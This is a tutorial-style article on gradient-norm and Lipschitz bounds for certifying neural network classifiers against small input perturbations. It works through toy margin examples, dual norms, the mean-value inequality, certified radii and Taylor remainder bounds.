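# Gradient-norm bounds on how much a neural network's output can change

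## What an input gradient measures and what a perturbation ball is

A gradient-norm bound uses a function's derivatives to limit how much its output can change when its input changes slightly. Such bounds are useful for neural networks because a network that labels photographs well can fail on a copy whose pixels differ from the original by amounts no person would notice. A tight enough bound would rule out this failure for every copy close to the photograph. As in school calculus, a short step along a curve changes its height only slightly if the curve stays nearly flat for the whole step. Checking flatness only at the starting point is much easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the change in height will be small.

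### Scores, margin and loss

An image classifier is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input is a list of pixel brightnesses, with 150,528 entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The output is a list of scores, one per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine how inputs become scores. The weights are fixed after training, so the network is then a function of its input x alone.

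Two inputs and two classes are enough to show all the definitions. Suppose a toy classifier computes

panda(x) = x₁² + 3x₂
wombat(x) = x₁ + x₂

At the input x = (1, 1) the panda score is 4 and the wombat score is 2, so the prediction is "panda". The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Here it is

m(x) = x₁² − x₁ + 2x₂

which equals 2 at (1, 1). While the margin is positive, the rival cannot win. A classifier with a thousand classes has 999 margins at each input, one per rival. For an input that the classifier gets right, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, turns this into a test of stability: if every margin stays positive throughout a set of nearby inputs, the classifier gives the correct label on the whole set.

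Training a classifier requires a single number for how bad its answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function first converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The loss is then minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the toy input is a panda, the correct class has probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. With only two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which depends only on the margin m and falls as the margin grows.

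### Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian

A partial derivative is the rate at which a function changes when one input moves and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. For the toy margin, the partial derivatives are 2x₁ − 1 and 2, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 2). Raising x₂ by 0.01 from there raises the margin by 0.02, while raising x₁ by 0.01 instead raises it by 0.0101, slightly more than the 0.01 predicted from the gradient.

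An input gradient is taken with respect to a network's inputs, with the weights held fixed, so it describes how a trained network responds to its data. Most of machine learning uses the gradient with respect to the weights instead. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives the function from a network's weights to its loss as its most important example, because training follows that function downhill. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, notes that studying input gradients is commonly called sensitivity analysis or saliency analysis, and that it can reveal how much one feature matters to a decision.

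For a perturbation δ, meaning a list of amounts to add to the inputs, the gradient g predicts a change of

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

in the output. This is the only way in which the gradient enters everything that follows.

An input gradient is defined for one scalar output, such as a score, a margin or a loss. For several outputs, we use the Jacobian, a matrix in which each row is the gradient of one output. At (1, 1), the toy classifier's Jacobian has the rows (2, 3) for panda and (1, 1) for wombat. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the margin's gradient, (1, 2).

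The Jacobian also connects the loss to the inputs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* shows that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the vector of softmax probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. In the toy case that is (−0.12, 0.12). Weighting the Jacobian's rows by these numbers and adding them gives a loss gradient with respect to the inputs of about (−0.12, −0.24), which is the margin's gradient times −0.12. It therefore matters whether a small gradient is the loss's or the margin's, because a more confident classifier would have a factor closer to zero, and so a smaller loss gradient, even if its margin were just as steep.

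The Hessian is the matrix of second partial derivatives of a scalar function, and it describes how the gradient changes from point to point. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) states that it is always symmetric for a twice-differentiable function. The only nonzero entry in the toy margin's Hessian is the second derivative with respect to x₁, which is 2, so moving x₁ from 1 to 1.1 changes the gradient from (1, 2) to (1.2, 2). Nonzero off-diagonal entries appear when inputs interact. For example, the function x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁), and its Hessian has ones off the diagonal and zeros on it because the slope along each input equals the value of the other.

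### Norms, balls and dual norms

Whether a change to the input is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest absolute value of any entry, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. All three are cases of the ℓp norm, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines as the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute entries, with the largest absolute entry as the case p = ∞.

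The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. For an image x, the ℓ∞ ball contains every image made by changing any number of pixels by at most ε each.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using the ℓ∞ norm on images. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than the precision of its data. This argument justifies only very small radii. Beyond those, the norm ball is a stipulation, and Zhao treats it as an explicit, reproducible definition of an attacker's power, not a complete theory of which pictures look alike to people.

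Once the perturbation has a norm, the gradient needs one too, and it is generally a different one. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general ℓp pairs with ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality then states that

|g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖q ‖δ‖p

for every g and δ. (*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) writes it under the name Cauchy–Schwarz, which more often refers to the ℓ2 case alone.)

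For the gradient g = (1, 2) and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the dual-norm bound on g·δ is (1 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.3. The perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.1) gives g·δ = 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is well within the bound, while δ = (0.1, 0.1) gives exactly 0.3. In the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, the bound is √5 × 0.1, about 0.22, and the perturbation that reaches it points along the gradient. For every gradient, some perturbation in the ball attains the bound, so the dual norm is the right measure of a gradient in the worst case.

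### Why the worst change and not the average one

Limiting the average change in the output might be sensible if perturbations came only from camera noise, but security researchers assume an attacker who picks the perturbation. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that such an attacker is very successful against image classifiers, and they named the resulting inputs adversarial examples. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an adversarial example by three conditions. The altered input must lie within a set distance of the original, it must belong to the same true class, and the classifier must be right about the original and wrong about the altered version. The true class must stay the same because an edit that turned a panda into a wombat ought to change the label. A panda photograph under a layer of noise is still a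 panda to a human viewer, so "wombat" is an error.

Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show that the worst perturbations of a given size can cause far more errors than average ones. On pixel values from 0 to 1, perturbations designed against three small networks, with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel, caused errors on 100% of the test digits. Random Gaussian noise of the same size caused errors on only 2.2% to 2.6%, compared with roughly 2% without noise, so testing with random noise alone would have suggested that the networks were very stable. In a separate comparison, about half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise of standard deviation 1, which made them hardly readable.

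The toy margin has gradient (1, 2), and the four corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 give predicted changes of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. These average to zero, but the worst one reduces the margin by 0.3. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect in full-size networks. An attacker can match each coordinate of the perturbation to the gradient so that the contributions add up, whereas random contributions would largely cancel. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) explains theoretically the gap between robustness to random and to adversarial perturbations in high-dimensional problems.

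The attacker's chances also depend on the margin. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that where a two-class ReLU network is exactly linear around an input, a step just longer than the margin divided by the ℓ2 norm of its gradient is enough to change the prediction. This holds if the linear region and the true class both extend that far. A smaller margin or a larger gradient therefore brings the nearest adversarial example closer.

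One well-known attack uses only the signs of the input gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel value of an ImageNet photograph by .007 in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. This step matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's number format, and it changed the answer of GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier. In August 2026, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reported that current models combining images and text remain vulnerable to visual attacks that use gradients from only the image-processing part.

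### Small at the input, or small everywhere in the ball

The pointwise gradient is the gradient at the original input only, while a whole-ball gradient bound is a number that the gradient's dual norm does not exceed at any input in the ball. They lead to similar formulas, which multiply either the pointwise gradient's dual norm or the whole-ball bound by the radius.

The toy margin shows the difference between a pointwise estimate and a bound over the whole ball. Take the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 1). The gradient at the centre has dual norm 3, which gives a pointwise estimate of 0.3 for the largest change in the margin. This is close but not a bound, because the margin at (1.1, 1.1) is 2.31, a change of 0.31. Across the ball, the first entry of the gradient reaches at most 1.2 and the dual norm never exceeds 3.2, so the margin can change by at most 0.32. Since the margin is 2 at the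 centre, this proves that the prediction is "panda" throughout the ball. For a ball of radius 1, the pointwise estimate is 3, the true largest change is 4 and the whole-ball bound is 5.

A small gradient at the input therefore supports the approximation that the output changes little nearby, which is accurate for small enough steps. Taylor's theorem bounds the error if the higher derivatives are also bounded. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues relied on this approximation and warned that higher-order terms may dominate for a perturbation of finite size, although their experiments suggested that the first-order term dominated in practice. A small gradient everywhere in the ball guarantees that the output changes little per unit of distance. Every norm ball is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the proof follows that line from one input to the other.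 For the ℓ2 norm, Luo and colleagues give the exact result that, over any convex set, the largest gradient norm of a differentiable function is the smallest constant that limits the output change per unit of distance.

The approximation is popular because it takes little compute. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, computes the gradient at one input in a single backward pass. But the ball contains infinitely many inputs, and checking the gradient at finitely many of them can't establish the largest gradient in the ball unless we know more about how the function behaves between those inputs.

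## A gradient bound over the whole ball and what it guarantees

Let L be a whole-ball gradient bound for a function f around an input x. Then every perturbation δ that stays in the ball satisfies

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

Mathematicians call this the mean-value inequality. Its proof uses nothing beyond the fundamental theorem of calculus and Hölder's inequality.

### The proof, one step at a time

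Move in a straight line from x to x + δ, and let t run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so that the position at time t is x + tδ. The output along the way, h(t) = f(x + tδ), depends on the single number t. By the chain rule its slope is ∇f(x + tδ)·δ, where ∇f(z) stands for the gradient of f at the point z. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the slope over the whole trip gives the total change:

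f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt

The ball is convex, so every point x + tδ lies inside it, and the gradient there has dual norm at most L. By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is between −L‖δ‖ and L‖δ‖ at every t. The integral is the average of the integrand along the path, so it lies in the same range, which completes the proof.

The integral is exact, so the derivation drops no higher-order terms. The toy margin from the previous section, x₁² − x₁ + 2x₂, shows how the integral accounts for curvature. From (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), its gradient is (1 + 0.2t, 2), so the slope in t is 0.3 + 0.02t, which integrates to the true change of 0.31. A Taylor expansion at (1, 1) would put 0.01 of this change in a second-order term. In the integral, that 0.01 comes from the gradient's growth along the path, and L already covers the gradient at every point on the path.

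*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses this integral to prove that a classifier's decision cannot change within a certain distance of an input. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves the same result more briefly, starting from the mean value theorem. For some s between 0 and 1, f(x + δ) − f(x) equals ∇f(x + sδ)·δ. In the toy case s is ½, since the gradient at the midpoint is (1.1, 2) and its product with (0.1, 0.1) is 0.31. In general s is not known in advance, so the bound on the gradient has to hold along the whole segment.

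### The local Lipschitz constant

The proof works for any pair of points in the ball, not just pairs that include the centre. A gradient bound over the whole ball therefore limits the output difference per unit of distance between any two points in it. The smallest such limit is the local Lipschitz constant of f on the ball.

When the gradient is continuous, this constant equals the largest dual norm in the ball. We already know that it can't be larger. At a point inside the ball where the gradient has dual norm G, a tiny step in the direction that attains the dual norm changes the output by almost exactly G per unit of distance, so the constant must be at least G. The same holds for points on the edge of the ball, because their gradients are limits of gradients inside. For the toy margin in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the largest dual norm is 3.2. The points (1.09, 1.09) and (1.1, 1.1) are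 0.01 apart and their margins differ by 0.0319, a ratio of 3.19, and closer pairs near that corner bring the ratio as near to 3.2 as we like.

The previous section gave this equality for the ℓ2 norm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the version for any ℓp norm and its dual ℓq, on any convex, closed and bounded set. The equality means that no single constant that bounds the rate of change between every pair of points in the ball can be smaller than the largest gradient norm.

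### Why the region has to be convex

Suppose the flat ring of points whose distance r from the origin lies between 1 and 2 is cut along the positive horizontal axis. Let f be the angle of a point in the cut ring, measured anticlockwise from the cut, so f runs from just above 0 to just below 2π. Its gradient is (−x₂, x₁)/r², whose ℓ2 norm, 1/r, never exceeds 1 on the ring.

Two points at distance 1.5 from the origin, one 0.01 radians above the cut and the other 0.01 radians below, are about 0.03 apart. With L = 1 the inequality would allow their angles to differ by at most about 0.03, but they differ by about 6.26. The proof fails at its first step, because the straight segment between the points crosses the cut and leaves the region where the gradient bound holds.

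Bernal-González, Jiménez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Lipschitz Differentiable Functions on Slit Domains*, study the same failure on regions such as a disc with a slit from its centre to its edge. They multiply the angle by a function that shrinks fast enough at the centre to keep the gradient bounded, since the angle's own gradient, 1/r, grows without limit there. They also prove that on many non-convex regions a bounded gradient still limits the output change per unit of distance, though by a larger constant. This holds if the ratio of the shortest path inside the region to the straight-line distance has a finite upper limit over all pairs of points. A disc with a wedge missing meets this condition because the detour round the tip of the wedge is never more than a fixed multiple of the straight-line distance. The slit disc does not, because points on either side of the slit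 can be arbitrarily close while the path between them stays long.

Norm balls are convex, so this objection does not apply to the certificates below. The part of a ball in which all pixel values stay between 0 and 1 is also convex, and Hein and Andriushchenko note that one may take the largest gradient over that smaller set. Bounding the gradient only on real photographs would not be enough, because the segment between two photographs passes through their midpoint, a double exposure that no camera may ever have produced in normal use.

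### Several outputs at once

The mean value theorem holds for a function with a single output but can fail for one with several. Suppose a point travels once round the unit circle, with position (cos t, sin t) as t goes from 0 to 2π. It ends where it began, so its total change is (0, 0). Its velocity, (−sin t, cos t), always has length 1, so 2π times the velocity never equals the total change. The theorem does hold for each coordinate separately, but at different times. The horizontal velocity is zero at t = π, and the vertical velocity is zero at t = π/2 and 3π/2.

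The inequality still holds because its proof by integration needs only that the length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, not that any single moment is representative. For a full turn around the unit circle, this gives 0 ≤ 2π. For a quarter turn, the point ends up √2 ≈ 1.41 from its start, and the bound is π/2 ≈ 1.57.

For a classifier, we can therefore bound the change in the whole list of scores by using a norm of the Jacobian in place of the gradient. But it is usually better to apply the scalar result to the margin over each rival class separately, since each margin is a single number.

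### Corners, and a staircase with no slope

The most troublesome premise for neural networks is that the gradient exists everywhere. The Cantor function shows that the result is false in general if the gradient exists only "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a set of total length zero (or zero area or volume, in more dimensions).

The function equals ½ on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1. It equals ¼ on the middle third of the left outer third and ¾ on the middle third of the right one, and the pattern continues forever in the intervals that remain. The flat pieces have total length 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A gradient bound of L = 0 is therefore correct at almost every point and would imply that the function never rises, yet the function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1.

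The function rises only on the leftover points. After n rounds, 2ⁿ intervals remain, each of length 1/3ⁿ, and the function rises by 1/2ⁿ across each one. The average slope on these intervals is (3/2)ⁿ, which grows without limit, so the function has no Lipschitz constant. The equation the proof relies on also fails, because the derivative integrates to 0 while the function changes by 1.

This matters because many networks have points without a gradient. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), which has a corner at z = 0, so a ReLU network has creases wherever a unit switches on or off. A gradient bound for these networks can therefore hold only almost everywhere, and the Cantor function shows that such a bound does not by itself limit how much a function can change.

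ReLU networks avoid this problem because we already know they are Lipschitz. Each layer's linear map stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and the ReLU never stretches them. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its functions' constants, so the whole network has a finite Lipschitz constant. This product may be far too large to be a useful bound, but here we only need it to be finite. A Lipschitz function's change along any segment is exactly the integral of its derivative along that segment. For a ReLU network, this is easy to see because its output along a segment consists of finitely many straight pieces joined end to end.

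By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point, but a segment has zero volume, so the function may have no gradient anywhere on it. For example, max(0, x₁) + x₂ has no gradient on the line x₁ = 0, although its output changes steadily along that line. We can close this gap by shifting the segment sideways by a tiny amount. On almost every parallel segment, the points without a gradient form a set of length zero, so the inequality holds there, and by continuity it also holds on the original segment. L therefore only needs to bound the gradient at the points of the ball where a gradient exists.

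Clarke's generalised gradient is a convenient way to write this down. At each point, it is the set of all limits of gradients at nearby points where the gradient exists, together with all weighted averages of those limits. In the example, the gradient is (0, 1) to the left of the crease and (1, 1) to its right, so the Clarke gradient on the crease is the set of all (a, 1) with a between 0 and 1. The norm of a weighted average is never larger than the largest norm among the vectors averaged, so including the averages does not raise the bound.

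Luo and colleagues express the local Lipschitz constant as the largest norm among all Clarke gradients in the region. They state the result for convex functions, and most networks are not convex, but the argument with the shifted segment uses only Lipschitz continuity. At the edge of the ball, the Clarke gradient also includes slopes from outside. For instance, max(0, x − 1) is zero on the interval from 0 to 1, yet its Clarke gradient at 1 includes the slope 1. The bound therefore remains valid but may be too large.

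*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* instead uses one-sided directional derivatives for ReLU networks. These measure the rate of change for a step in one chosen direction, and they exist even on a crease of such a network. Neither approach helps if a network begins by rounding its pixel values, because rounding makes the output jump. A function with jumps is not Lipschitz, even if it is flat between them.

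### From a gradient bound to a certified radius

Let m be the margin over one rival, and let L bound the dual norm of the margin's gradient throughout a ball of radius R around x. For every perturbation of size at most R, the mean-value inequality gives

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than m(x)/L. Both conditions have to hold at once, so the certified radius is

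min( m(x)/L, R )

No perturbation smaller than this can make the rival win. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* illustrates the argument with a double cone whose tip lies on the graph of the margin at x and whose sides have slopes L and −L. The graph stays inside the cone, so it cannot reach zero before the cone's lower side does.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the ball has radius R = 0.5. If L = 5, then 2/5 = 0.4, which lies inside the ball, so the certified radius is 0.4. If a smoother classifier has L = 3, the quotient is about 0.67, but the certified radius is only 0.5 because the gradient bound is only known to hold inside the ball.

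The cap is needed because L bounds the gradient only inside the ball. In the second case, the margin is still at least 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 at the edge of the ball. If the slope just outside were −100, the margin could fall to zero after a further 0.005, at a distance of 0.505. A certificate of 0.67 would then be false, even though the bound of 3 is correct inside the ball.

Enlarging the ball raises the cap but may also raise L, because the ball then contains more points. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore choose the R that gives the largest certificate. The toy margin has gradient (2x₁ − 1, 2), whose largest ℓ1 norm in the ℓ∞ ball of radius R around (1, 1) is 3 + 2R. The margin at (1, 1) is 2, so the certificates are as follows.

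| Ball radius R | Gradient bound L | Margin / L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best choice is R = 0.5, where the two limits are equal. The cap limits the guarantee if the ball is smaller, and the steeper gradients limit it if the ball is larger.

A classifier with many classes needs one such calculation for each rival class. The guaranteed radius is the smallest result, which may not come from the runner-up. If one rival's score is 2 below the top score with L = 5, and another's is 3 below with L = 10, the second gives the smaller radius, 0.3 rather than 0.4 (assuming that R is larger than both).

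The size of L means little without the margin. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 also multiplies every margin and gradient by 100. The predictions stay the same, and so do the certified radii if R does not change.

Bounding the gradient of the margin directly can also give a tighter bound than bounding the gradients of the two scores separately. At (1, 1), the gradients of the toy panda and wombat scores have ℓ1 norms of 5 and 2, for a total of 7, but the margin's gradient has an ℓ1 norm of only 3, because much of the change in the two scores is shared and cancels in the difference. Hein and Andriushchenko call the constant for the difference the local cross-Lipschitz constant.

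Their other gain came from using local constants. A very robust classifier's output would barely change over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. A single constant for the entire input space would have to be large enough for those transitions, even at inputs far from them. In their experiments with networks of one hidden layer, local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than bounds derived from global constants, which makes the radius for a given margin up to 8 times larger, unless the cap limits it. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) also reports earlier findings that the local constant is a better indicator of adversarial robustness than the global one. All of this assumes that a valid L is known. Finding one for a deep network is a much harder problem, which a later section covers.

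### How the bound can overstate the change

A small enough L proves that a classifier is robust at an input, but a large L does not prove that it is fragile. *The robust way to stack and bag* makes the same point about computed upper bounds. In the toy example, the best certificate was 0.5, but the margin first reaches zero at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.875, at the point (0.5, 0.125).

Within the ball of radius 0.5, the bound allows the margin to fall by 4 × 0.5 = 2, but the largest possible fall is 1.25, reached at (0.5, 0.5). The value L = 4 comes from the right-hand edge of the ball, where x₁ = 1.5, whereas an attacker who wants to lower the margin moves left, where the gradient is smaller. Along that path its ℓ1 norm falls steadily from 3 to 2 and averages 2.5, which gives the actual fall of 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. All of the error here comes from replacing the average along the path with the maximum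 over the ball. In other cases Hölder's inequality adds more error, because it bounds the effect of each step by that of a step in the worst direction for the gradient at that point. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the bound is exact for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

One way to recover some of the loss is to notice that an attack always starts at x. The Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of points, including pairs that are both far from x. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define an anchored Lipschitz constant, which keeps one of the two points fixed at x:

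L(x) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all other points y

The anchored constant is the slope of the steepest chord from x, while the ordinary constant is the slope of the steepest chord anywhere. The anchored constant is therefore never larger, and Entesari and colleagues show that it can replace the ordinary constant in the certificate. For the toy margin, the anchored constant in a ball of radius R is 3 + R instead of 3 + 2R, which raises the best certificate from 0.5 to about 0.56. That is still well short of 0.875, partly because the steepest chord leads to a higher margin, which doesn't help an attacker.

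The paper's example is tanh, an S-shaped function that many networks have used in place of the ReLU. It rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1, so its global Lipschitz constant is 1. At x = 2 the curve is almost flat. Any chord from there to the steep middle part also spans the flat stretch, which lowers the chord's slope, so the anchored constant at 2 is below 0.582.

If the margin were tanh(x), it would be about 0.96 at x = 2, and the prediction would change at x = 0, a distance of 2 away. The global constant certifies a radius of 0.96, and the anchored constant certifies about 1.66. Using only the derivative at x = 2, about 0.07, would give a radius of 13.6.

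## The gradient at one point and the Taylor remainder

The radius of 13.6 would be right if tanh kept the slope it has at x = 2. At that slope, tanh would fall by 0.14 from x = 2 to x = 0, but it falls by 0.96. The Taylor remainder accounts for the other 0.82. The gradient at one point doesn't bound how much the output can change within a ball unless we can also bound this remainder.

### Taylor's theorem to first order

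For a function f with a gradient at x, write

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + R(δ)

where R(δ) is the remainder. In its most basic form, Taylor's theorem states that R(δ)/‖δ‖ shrinks to zero as δ does. This makes the gradient a good description of f close to x, but it gives no number for the error at any particular distance.

If the gradient is continuous, the integral from the previous section supplies an exact formula. Subtracting ∇f(x)·δ from it leaves

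R(δ) = ∫₀¹ (∇f(x + tδ) − ∇f(x))·δ dt

so the remainder is the effect of the gradient's drift along the path. If f also has continuous second derivatives, we can write the same quantity with the Hessian H:

R(δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(x + tδ)δ dt

δᵀHδ is the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of inputs, and it equals the second derivative of the output with respect to t. The weight 1 − t appears because curvature at t changes the slope over the remaining 1 − t of the path, so curvature near the start has more effect on the output than the same curvature near the end.

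The Lagrange form replaces the integral with a single point. For some s between 0 and 1,

R(δ) = ½ δᵀH(x + sδ)δ

The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives this from the integral. The weights 1 − t integrate to ½, so the integral is half of a weighted average of the second derivative along the path. If the second derivative is continuous, it must equal that average somewhere on the path. For the toy margin and the step (0.1, 0.1), δᵀHδ is 0.02 at every point, so the second-order term is 0.01, as found earlier.

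The textbook also states that the Lagrange form fails for a function with several outputs. For the point that travels once round the unit circle, the starting velocity predicts a displacement of (0, 2π). The true displacement is zero, so the remainder has length 2π, or about 6.3. The point's acceleration always has length 1, so the Lagrange form would require a remainder of length ½(2π)², about 19.7, which is still a valid upper limit on the true length. *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (Patil, Fallin and colleagues, 2026) gives each output its own unknown intermediate point. *ZOIF* (2026), a method for selecting a language model's training data, uses the Hessian's average over the path, which is also exact for functions with several outputs.

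### A bound from one gradient and one curvature bound

Let g be the dual norm of ∇f(x), and let r be the radius of the ball. Let M be a curvature bound such that, at any point in the ball at distance d from x, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most Md in the dual norm.

At time t the path has covered a distance of t‖δ‖, so the gradient has drifted by at most Mt‖δ‖. By Hölder's inequality, the integrand in the first formula for R(δ) is then at most Mt‖δ‖². The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives

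|R(δ)| ≤ M‖δ‖²/2

The linear term is at most g‖δ‖, and ‖δ‖ is at most r. Adding the two gives

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ gr + Mr²/2

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) proves the bound on the remainder in this way for the ℓ2 norm on any convex set. *TUON* (2026), a paper about an optimiser for training language models, proves the upper half of the bound for any norm and its dual. Optimisation researchers call the upper half the descent lemma and usually apply it to a network's weights, but the proof is the same for inputs.

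For a twice-differentiable function, any upper bound on the Hessian's norm throughout the ball is a valid M. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) proves this for ℓ2, where the Hessian's norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. For another norm, M must be at least the dual norm of Hv for every vector v of norm at most 1, throughout the ball. The toy margin has Hv = (2v₁, 0), so M = 2 for an ℓ∞ ball.

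### Why the factor is one half

The curvature bound also produces a whole-ball gradient bound. The gradient has dual norm g at the centre and drifts by at most Mr, so nowhere in the ball does it exceed g + Mr. Putting L = g + Mr into the mean-value inequality gives

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ gr + Mr²

This is correct but crude, because it applies the slope bound at the edge of the ball to the whole path. The bound on the slope rises linearly from g at the centre to g + Mr at the edge, so its average is g + Mr/2. Multiplying this average by r recovers gr + Mr²/2.

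For the toy margin in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, g = 3 and M = 2. The sharper bound is 3 + 1 = 4, which is the true largest change. The crude bound is 3 + 2 = 5, the same as the whole-ball bound in the first section.

When the gradient is small and the curvature is large, for example with g = 0.1, M = 4 and r = 0.5, the first-order estimate of the largest change is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, but the remainder can reach 4 × 0.25/2 = 0.5, ten times as much. The two bounds are therefore 0.55 and 1.05. The function 0.1u + 2u² attains the bound of 0.55, since it has exactly this g and M at u = 0 and rises by 0.55 when u goes from 0 to 0.5.

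A whole-ball bound obtained in some other way may be much better than either. The function sin(50u)/50 has a slope of at most 1 everywhere, so over a distance of 1 it can change by at most 1. Its second derivative reaches 50, so the bound from g and M at u = 0 is 1 + 25 = 26. (The true largest change is 0.02.)

If we know both L and M, we can combine them. The slope at distance d from x is at most the smaller of g + Md and L, and integrating that limit gives

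Lr − (L − g)²/(2M)

once r exceeds (L − g)/M. In the example with g = 0.1, M = 4 and r = 0.5, suppose we also know that L = 1. The combined bound is then about 0.40, compared with 0.5 from L alone and 0.55 from g and M.

### The radius at which the remainder can match the first-order term

The largest possible remainder, Mr²/2, equals the first-order term gr when

r = 2g/M

At radius r, the ratio of the remainder bound to the first-order term is r divided by the crossover radius, 2g/M. The first-order estimate is therefore guaranteed to be accurate to within 10% only up to a tenth of the crossover radius. With g = 0.1 and M = 4, the crossover radius is 0.05, so the guarantee holds up to r = 0.005.

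| Radius r | First-order estimate gr | Largest remainder Mr²/2 | gr + Mr²/2 | gr + Mr² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.00055 | 0.0006 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

If M stays the same, a smaller gradient makes the crossover radius smaller, so the first-order estimate becomes less reliable. This is a problem for anyone who takes a small gradient as evidence of stability. In the last row, reducing g from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the first-order estimate from 0.05 to 0.005, but improves the guarantee only from 0.55 to 0.505.

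Rescaling the output doesn't help, since it multiplies g and M by the same factor and leaves 2g/M where it was.

### When the remainder makes the change smaller

The remainder can have the opposite sign to the first-order term and offset part of it. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, the first-order estimate of how far an attacker can lower the toy margin is 1.5. The largest possible fall is 1.25, because the remainder adds 0.25 to the margin. The same curvature makes the largest rise 1.75.

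For tanh at 0, the remainder reduces the change in both directions. The slope there is 1, so the first-order estimate for r = 2 is a change of 2, but the curve flattens and tanh changes by only 0.96. So the product gr is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the largest change in the ball.

A curvature bound also implies that a step of length r in the direction of steepest change alters the output by at least gr − Mr²/2. For g = 0.1 and M = 4, a step of 0.025 changes the output by at least 0.00125. This lower limit falls to zero at the crossover radius of 0.05, where the function 0.1u − 2u² returns to its starting value.

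### Stationary points

At a stationary point, g = 0, so the first-order estimate is zero for every radius and understates any change that occurs. The crossover radius is also zero, and the whole guarantee comes from the curvature term, Mr²/2. For example, the function x₁x₂ has gradient (0, 0) at the origin, but in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around it the function rises or falls by up to 0.01, which equals Mr²/2 with M = 2.

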